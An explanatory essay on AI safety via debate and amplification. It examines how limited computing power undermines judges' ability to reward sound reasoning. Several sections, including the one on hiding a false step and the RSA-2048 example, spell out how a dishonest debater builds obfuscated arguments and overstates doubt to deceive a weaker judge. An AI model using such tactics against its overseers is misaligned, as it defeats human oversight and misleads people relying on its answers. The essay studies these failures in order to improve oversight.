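# Bounded rationality as a standard for judging reasoning in AI debate and amplification

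## What is being asked of the debater and the judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, and the winner receives a reward. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2018, along with a related method called amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Much of the early theory assumes AI systems with unlimited computing power. Real systems are bounded reasoners, which means they have limited time, memory and computing power, and they will sometimes be wrong for that reason alone.

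Suppose a debater receives the source code of a two-million-line program and has one hour of computing time to decide whether any input can make the program write outside its own memory. The debater traces the routines that handle memory, runs a few million test inputs, finds nothing, and answers that the program is almost certainly safe. A month later, someone finds a forty-byte input that causes such a write.

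A wrong answer does not show that the debater reasoned badly. An hour of testing cannot cover all 2^320 possible forty-byte inputs, and the debater may have used the hour as well as possible. Or it may have skipped a routine that any competent reader would have distrusted. A judge who learns only that the answer was false cannot tell which happened, and during the debate the judge would not even know that the answer was false.

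### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Debaters train by playing against copies of themselves, much as Go programs do. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

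"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it, with each side choosing the strongest reply it can find. If Bob's best attack on Alaska fails, the judge has some evidence that the attacks he didn't try would fail too. The strength of that evidence depends on how good Bob is at finding attacks.

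The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, a liar loses to an equally strong opponent, so training should push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some judges and questions but not others.

### What unlimited computation buys

To get a theorem from this, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. An algorithm whose steps double with every extra digit of input exceeds this limit. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary between feasible and infeasible computation.

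Such a judge, working alone, can answer only fairly easy questions. With one debater supplying a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check; this is the class called NP. With an opponent who replies, the reach grows again. Write *q* for the question and *H* for the judge, who outputs 1 for yes. A two-statement debate settles whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

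that is, whether Alice has some statement *x* that wins the judge over whatever *y* Bob says back. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the whole of PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play produces the right answer. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is such a problem.

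For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2^200. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat this until, after 200 halvings, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. *Writeup*, a 2019 report on debate research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a smaller example. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Pressed on the lower half, the same debater has to claim five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then two primes above 5 and up to 10, where the judge can see that there is only 7.

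In the large version, the judge settles a count over more than 10^60 numbers with some arithmetic and one primality test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later reduced the judge's work further. It proves that whenever efficient debate can decide a problem, a judge can decide it by consulting the transcript a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The debaters do the rest of the computation. To play honestly, Alice has to know exactly how many primes lie below 2^200, and the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10^30 steps. Bob needs comparable power to know which half to attack. The 2018 paper's theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computational power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and say they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety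 via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) identify the same assumption, that the honest debater can simulate a computation for exponentially many steps, as the framework's weak point.

The prime debate breaks down when both debaters have bounded computing power. Alice could still estimate the count of primes very closely, using known formulas, but she has to give an exact number, and any exact number she gives is almost surely false. Bob can be nearly certain that it is false and still have no idea which half to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this an obfuscated argument. It concludes that when the honest debater is bounded, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing resources to verify.

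Training creates a further gap between the theorem and practice. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy may exist without the debaters being able to find it. They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people comes from raw computation. Even a superhuman system, they argue, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone the PSPACE-hard ones. A system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice; their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That seems right for the debater with the two million lines of code. No method can answer its question for every possible program, but it has an hour to search this one and a learned sense of where such bugs tend to be.

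### Amplification and HCH

Amplification starts with a person who cannot answer a question but can see how to break it into smaller questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pair a human expert, H, with a model, X. Given a question, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and X answers it. After a few such exchanges, H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Training then adjusts X to predict the pair's answer from the question alone.

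At the start X answers at random, so H has no useful help and can answer only simple questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so the experiments don't test whether people can split up the questions they care about.

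Amplification approximates an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In an interview with Filan (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained it with the holiday question. You pass subquestions to copies of yourself. One looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, and another checks the travel rules. Each copy may consult further copies. The answer at the top stands in for what you would conclude with far more time and help than you have, although each person in the tree does only a small piece of the thinking.

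Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they regard the two as nearly equivalent. PSPACE has two standard descriptions, one as games of polynomial length, which matches debate, and one as recursion to polynomial depth, which matches amplification. Barnes describes amplification as learning to imitate a whole tree, and debate as taking one path down it. The model that answers in amplification corresponds to a debater, the person who combines the subanswers corresponds to the judge, and the person who thinks up subquestions corresponds loosely to the opposing debater. This last match is loose because a model in the questioner's role learns by imitating people, while an opponent is rewarded for finding problems. Debate can therefore still work when no human would think of the crucial question. The attraction of amplification is that independent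 copies of the model answer the subquestions, whereas the answers in a debate come from a party with a position to defend.

Amplification and debate both depend on a person to tell whether a bounded reasoner's steps are sound. Amplification has no outside measure of a good answer; Christiano and colleagues say that what counts as good is implicit in how the person decides to combine the subanswers. If that person has no sound way of handling a half-finished calculation, the model will learn an unsound one. Amplification therefore needs a core of reasoning, a small set of moves that people can apply and recognise as sound, while debate needs a judge who can recognise sound reasoning when a debater presents it.

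### Truth, honesty and good use of resources

A judge might reward a true answer, an honest report of what the debater believes, or a belief that the debater reached by using its time and computing power well. There is little reason to distinguish these when debaters have unlimited time and computing power, because such a debater knows the truth and an honest report of its belief is also a true answer.

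Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define precisely how truth and honesty are related. When an agent is asked about a variable Y, the answer *y* is truthful if Y equals *y*, and honest if *y* is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent, in a position to guess Y correctly, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. A less capable agent can give an honest answer that is not truthful. They note that truth may be too much to ask of such an agent, but that any agent can be honest, however limited.

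By these definitions, the debater that searched the program carefully and missed the bug was honest but untruthful. A lazier debater might spend its hour reading the programmers' comments and sincerely conclude that the program is safe because the comments sound confident and have no spelling mistakes. It is just as honest as the first. If the program happens to have no bugs, it is also truthful, and a judge who rewards truth and honesty will give it full reward. A third debater that searched superbly, found the bug and lied about it would have used its hour better than either of the others.

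Friedl and colleagues deliberately leave this last dimension out. They assume that every agent makes optimal use of its own model of the world, and set aside any advantage from greater computing power. That assumption removes the difficulty in the program case. The debater has the source code, which determines whether the bug is present, so a reasoner that made full use of the code would answer with certainty. The debater's doubt is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. A debater that says "ninety-nine per cent safe" hasn't finished the calculation, and it isn't obvious what would make 99 the right figure rather than 90.

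Honesty is also hard to enforce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a partial solution. Testers ask a model for its view under neutral conditions and again under pressure to mislead. They score honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. The reader of comments would score well on honesty. Friedl and colleagues use code to illustrate a problem with training for honesty. A model learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer whose labels are always right during training. It may learn to predict whether the code is correct or how the engineer would label it. Both fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only on code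 with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) preferred truth to honesty as the standard, partly because honesty has a loophole they call strategic delusion. A system that benefits from asserting a falsehood, but must pass honesty checks, does best by coming to believe it. Since nobody can be right every time, they proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems at the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This comes close to a standard of good reasoning, because it can excuse a system that was unlucky in its search. But the test is what AI systems in general could have recognised, not what this debater could have done in the hour it had. It also doesn't penalise a careless claim that careful work would have supported anyway.

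Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge doesn't know, so the judge has to rely on what the debaters present. If the judge did know the answers, rewarding correct ones should also reward good reasoning in the long run, because better reasoners are right more often and bad luck would average out over many debates.

A debater can easily win by exaggerating its confidence. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and a rival says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever put more weight on the answer that turned out right, the rival wins 98 times in 100. They propose a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating its real probability. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest debater loses about 0.10 points per claim and the overconfident one about 0.18, because the rule heavily penalizes its rare misses.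 This removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided that someone eventually settles the claim, but it does not measure either debater against what its budget allowed.

The instructions to the judge also matter. Barnes and colleagues had their judges assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and accept as true any claim on which both debaters agreed. Looking for evidence of a lie is much easier than weighing two cases against each other, and if honesty wins under those conditions, optimal play is honest. The rule about agreement is risky for bounded debaters. If two copies of the same model miss the same bug, they will agree that the program is clean, and the judge will accept this even though neither debater has lied.

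A standard for bounded debaters therefore has to meet two demands. It must define good reasoning under limits precisely enough that the hour's work can be judged whether or not the bug turns up. It must also let a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and cannot redo that work, recognise reasoning that meets the definition. Either demand is easy to meet alone. "The debater ran the best program that its machine could run in an hour" is a good definition, but the judge cannot check it. Any judge can check that the debater listed its steps and admitted some doubt, but a debater who only read the comments could pass that check too.

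## Why is checking the argument for flaws not enough?

A judge could look only at the argument a debater presents, ignoring how it used its hour, and rely on the opponent to point out any false step. As in the debate about primes, this fails when the opponent knows that some step is wrong but can't find which one. A group at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020 while testing debate with people.

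### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues had people who knew physics well stand in for advanced AI systems, and people who knew little physics act as judges. They wanted rules that would let a layperson get good answers from an expert. They thought that paying physicists according to how good their answers looked to a layperson would encourage lazy and incorrect answers.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but easily mislead readers. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

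The early debates fell well short of that. Judges hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters weren't reliable either. Barnes and Christiano later screened judges with a short test. To qualify, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

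The researchers were able to fix some of the failures. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers imposed a structure. Each side backed its answer with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One would say "the iceberg" and mean the ice with its air bubble in one round and the ice alone in another, depending on which helped answer the current objection. The researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy hasn't seen the later rounds, so it can't choose the meaning that suits them and has to settle on one or risk contradicting itself. People can't be copied, so in a debate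 between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

Under the rules, debaters also lost a small part of their score each time they chose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake lies can accept several of these deductions, because it regains the points on reaching the mistake, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding one.

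That rule works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes played both sides in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and therefore the longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the judge would then have been comparing two whole arguments, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

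By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose with an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had raised the possibility in theory years earlier. The new observation was that people could do it in ordinary language, without cryptography.

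There is little experimental evidence for this. Barnes and Christiano published example arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, but no figures for how often such arguments fool judges. Barnes told Filan that the group had not shown the effect robustly or systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that people could get good at writing them with practice. Barnes also suspected that people may be naturally poor at this strategy, in which case AI debaters could be better at it.

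### How to hide a false step

The logical case is much firmer, because there is an explicit recipe. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks some claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as either debater can tell, and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In logic, an implication is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Claims (1) and (2) together would prove F, which is false, so they can't both be true. If A is false, then (1) is false and (2) is true. If A is true, then (1) is true and (2) is false. The honest debater would have to know whether A is true to say which claim is false.

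The dishonest debater now supports each claim with two more. For A it picks a new claim B, and for A ⇒ F a new claim C, each again about 50% likely:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claim (1.2) looks odd, but if A is true, then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. It would be more natural to support A with B and B ⇒ A, but B might be false even when A is true, which would give the opponent an extra error to find.

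| A | B | C | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | true | either | (1.1) B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

In the second row, F is false and A is true, so A ⇒ F is false. C is also false, so (2.1) is true. Claim (2.2) is then an implication with a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. Each row has a probability of about one in four.

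The same step can be repeated at any depth. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. Every round therefore doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, and 20 random checks would find the false one in about one of every 50,000 debates.

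The honest debater can't do much better than the judge. It is certain that F is false, but that certainty is spread across the 1,024 claims, so when asked about any one of them, it has to say that the claim is about 99.9% likely to be true.

People don't usually argue about things like icebergs in nested implications, so Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it would really help. The debater then repeats this for the subclaim, or for the step from the subclaim to the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily from them.

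For example, suppose a crash report has convinced both debaters that the two-million-line program writes outside its own memory somewhere. The dishonest debater argues that the program is safe because its first million lines and its second million lines are both safe. After ten rounds of halving, there are 1,024 blocks of about 2,000 lines each. The honest debater is sure that at least one block is faulty, but it can't say which one unless it has already mostly located the bug.

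An argument can contain many errors and still be hard to refute. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count exactly over short intervals but have only a rough estimate for longer ones. Both also know the exact total for one long interval, and the dishonest debater claims 1,000 more. For each half of the interval, it takes the estimate and adds half of the discrepancy, so each half comes out about 500 too high. This is well within the error of the estimate, so the honest debater can't tell which half to attack. The excess per interval halves at every split and reaches about one after ten splits. From then on, more and more of the dishonest debater's figures are correct. If it takes twenty splits to reach intervals short enough to count, only about one in a thousand of them contains an error.

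Barnes and Christiano found a way for the honest debater to state what it knows. Under their rules, a debater answers each of its opponent's subquestions assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can therefore give A a probability of 50%, and A ⇒ F a probability of zero given A. These probabilities correctly imply that at least one of the two claims is wrong. But they don't help to find the error, and if the debate moves on to A ⇒ F, the dishonest debater may assume A whether or not it is true.

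### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Researchers can easily show that the number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is extremely hard.

The 2,048-bit number was still unfactored in early December 2026. Rumours that an AI system had broken RSA encryption were false, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The public factoring record is 896 bits, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI*. An Anthropic engineer set that record in September 2026 with help from the company's model Claude, in ten days of computing on up to 2,048 graphics processors.

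Now suppose that two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 is composite. The honest debater runs a primality test, which reports that it is, and supports the test with a proof in two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never wrongly labels a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so the number has no factors to find. It chooses X so that the two halves of the argument look equally likely to be wrong. (For this to work, both claims have to concern the smaller of the two factors. The larger one always exceeds the square root of the number, which would tell the honest debater where to object.)

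The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. If it could reliably say which, it could factor RSA-2048 by asking the same question about narrower and narrower ranges, for about a thousand rounds. It can truthfully say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, because its own argument is sound. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the primality test.

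Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would really defeat a debate. Looking for a mistake in a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge of that. Failing to find a mistake is then good evidence that the proof contains none, while failing to find a factor is hardly evidence at all, because nobody would expect to find one. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof, and Barnes raised a similar reservation with Filan, saying that the proof would not be very long. Some proofs of this kind are very short. For example, Fermat's little theorem, which gives a test that never calls a prime composite, has a proof that fits on a page.

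Judges could also learn to reject any argument that depends on the opponent's failure to factor a large number. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments because those have no such feature for judges to recognize.

### Why honest arguments look the same

If honest arguments were short and tidy, a judge could distrust anything long and convoluted. To check whether they are, Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two of their physics questions as trees. Each node is a subquestion with the two debaters' answers, and the branches end in claims for the judge to decide.

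The honest trees were also large, with around 30 nodes when less than half of the tree had been expanded. In a tree for a question about three icebergs, only one branch had reached an endpoint after more than 20 nodes. The honest side would probably have lost at one of those nodes, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The honest side would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

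The debaters also barely disagreed at the endpoints, where the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater there, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. Small gaps matter because the conclusion depends on many steps. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% per step, the chance is 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore defeat a sound argument by expressing mild doubt about every step, without naming a mistake.

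Honest and obfuscated arguments look nearly identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that errors in a complicated argument are unlikely enough for the judge to trust it, and the other says that it probably contains an error but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one, so a judge who checks 20 steps will usually find no errors in either.

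A judge can't reliably catch the dishonest debater by asking whether its argument is the real reason for its belief. An obfuscated argument clearly isn't the real reason, but honest debaters often can't give their real reasons either. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no grounds to trust, and then have to build a longer argument for the judge.

To break the tie, the honest debater would also have to convince the judge that if its argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it. The opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence that the argument is sound. Without that premise, it is very weak evidence. For example, if the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and the opponent would find an existing flaw only 2% of the time, then the opponent finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from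 50% to 49.5%.

Barnes and Christiano describe three ways the honest debater can get stuck. The premise may be false, because the argument is too big to search. The debater may not know whether the premise is true. Or the debater may know it is true only from having seen many similar cases, and have no way to convey this to the judge.

### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that, if experts can build arguments that equally good experts can't refute, the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is one of them. The judge would then only need to agree that the argument looks designed to hide a flaw, without having to find the flaw.

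Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would be enough. The argument may well look suspicious to the expert, but the dishonest debater only needs to keep it from looking suspicious to the judge, and the expert's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Barnes's example was a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will be clean. The physicist may be right, but the feeling comes from patterns in past experience, so the judge has no chain of steps to follow.

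How much this matters probably varies by subject. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, one might notice that an argument looks fishy because reasoning from energy is generally simpler than reasoning from forces. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Debate is meant for subjects that the judge doesn't understand, so the judge often won't know either.

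### How far bounded debaters can reach

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote from the other's text and demand support for any unsupported statement. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it restricts debate to arguments short enough to write down.

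The original hope for debate was much greater. With debaters of unlimited computing power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, so no debater could recite it. But if an opponent can ask saved copies of the debater about any line, the debater has to answer as though the whole proof were already fixed, or contradict itself. In principle, then, a judge could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it in steps that a person could understand, however many it took.

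Barnes and Christiano now think that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and sends Arthur a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may make random choices, such as which lines to test. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

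- When the true answer is yes, there is some proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- When the true answer is no, Arthur rejects every proof with probability at least 2/3.

MA is therefore much like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and will sometimes be wrong. Complexity theorists expect MA to be far smaller than PSPACE. Real debaters may not be able to prove even everything in MA, because they have to find each proof with the computing power they have, while Merlin can find any proof that exists.

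The definition of MA also has no opponent. Without an opponent who can lead the judge to a flaw, the judge has to check enough of the argument to be confident that no step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with the computing power to do this could skip the debate, have both sides write out their proofs, and check them with, for example, a model trained to imitate a human reader. They note that amplification faces the same limit when a person splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

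Some arguments are still safe to trust. An argument may be small enough, relative to the computing power used in training, that the debaters would find even a single flaw. It may also be robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false. If a false conclusion required errors in a tenth of the steps, checking 20 steps at random would find at least one error 88% of the time. Later debate rules build on this idea.

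Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small or robust enough. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. A judge who accepts only checkable arguments will therefore reject a lot of sound reasoning.

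## What does it mean to use limited computation well?

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument could still assess how well the debater used its limited computation, but would need a definition of using it well. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several since the 1950s. They mostly wanted to describe people or design machines, so they rarely asked whether an outsider could tell if a reasoner met the definition.

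### Good results and good procedures

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 description of the task, which was to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon separated two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions. For example, if someone wants the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, the prices and requirements determine the right diet, however they find it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Judging this for the diet problem means asking how good the method of calculation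 is and how much computing it needs.

The two differ when nobody can compute the best answer. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. Simon argued that a theory of rationality for such problems must be about efficient ways to find good solutions, because prescribing a solution is pointless if no feasible procedure can find it.

One such procedure is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, then taking it. Simon reported that expert chess players do this. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, rely on a large memory of familiar patterns, and stop when a move looks good enough. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Both methods produce excellent chess, so a judge can't define "appropriate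 deliberation" without considering who is deliberating. Simon thought a theory of procedural rationality would look more like molecular biology, with its long catalogue of mechanisms, than like the laws of motion.

### When to stop calculating

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good offered a more precise standard. He defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Type I rationality also maximizes expected utility but ignores deliberation costs.

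Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to individual calculations. The value of a computation is the amount by which it can be expected to improve the decision, minus its cost:

value of computation = E[value of the best option after computing] − value of the best option now − cost

Liu (1999) says in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* that a reasoner should skip a calculation if the likely gain is not worth the time, or if no result could change the choice.

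Suppose a company must either release the two-million-line program now or delay it for a rewrite. Delaying is worth 60, and releasing now is worth 100 if the program has no memory bug and −100 if it has one. The company's analyst thinks a bug is 10% likely, so releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average, more than the 60 from delaying.

The analyst could first run a check that costs 5 and has a 50% chance of finding a bug if there is one. The check would find a bug in 5% of cases. In those cases the company would delay and get 60 instead of −100, an improvement of 160. The expected improvement is 0.05 × 160 = 8, and the value of the computation is 8 − 5 = 3, so the analyst should run the check.

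If the check finds nothing, the probability of a bug falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A second check with the same cost and the same chance of success would find a bug in about 2.6% of cases, for an expected improvement of 4.2. That is less than the check's cost of 5, so the analyst should stop and the company should release the program. Stopping is the right decision even though about one such release in 19 will have a bug.

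Releasing is better than delaying whenever the probability of a bug is below 20%. A calculation that could only move the estimate from 10% to somewhere between 8% and 12% therefore has no value for this decision, even if it is informative. A calculation that takes no time or other resources can't do any harm on average, because the analyst can ignore the result. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this as Bayesian lore, sometimes called Good's principle, which holds that apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning.

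Judging calculations one at a time can go wrong because two checks may each be useless alone but valuable together, as when each reveals half of a password. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) notes that choosing the best series of calculations is computationally intractable, and proposes a way for a program to learn an approximation. The method uses the fact that the true value of information lies between the value one step ahead and the value of perfect information. In the release example, perfect information is worth 0.1 × 160 = 16, so no plan of checks with an expected cost above 16 can be worthwhile.

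A judge could follow this arithmetic, but the inputs come from the debater. If the debater says the first check has only a 30% chance of finding a bug, the expected improvement drops to 4.8 and the calculation favors skipping the check. A judge who has never looked for such bugs can't tell whether 30% or 50% is right, so a small lie about this one number is enough to justify skipping the check.

### The best program for a given machine

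Russell and Subramanian thought that type II rationality asks for too much when it applies to a single decision. A type II chess program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it could find within the time limit. But working out which positions those are may take far more computing than examining them. They proposed optimising the program instead of each separate train of thought. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

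*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L_M* of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. *V* is the average utility that results when program *l* runs on machine *M* in those environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest *V*. Delay needs no separate penalty because *V* already includes the effects of late answers. A program that searches chess to the end would eventually choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose every game by running out of time.

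Bounded optimality is always achievable, because some program among those a machine can run must have the highest value, but that program can be hard to find. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would get the best results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which.

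They could find the best program in simpler cases. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best answer it has finished.

| When the answer is due | Best program | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 6 seconds | The 5-second procedure | 0.5 |
| After exactly 10 seconds | The 7-second procedure | 0.7 |
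| At a random moment within 10 seconds | The 2-second procedure, then the 5-second one | 0.25 |

With a random deadline, the 7-second procedure alone would score only 0.21, because it usually wouldn't finish in time. The 5-second procedure alone ties for first place. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

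*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses a similar idea to explain human behaviour as the best use of the mind's limited resources. A researcher describes the problem that a mental process solves, assumes which operations the mind can perform and what resources each one uses, and works out the best way to solve the problem with those operations. The researcher then compares this prediction with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

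### The primality game

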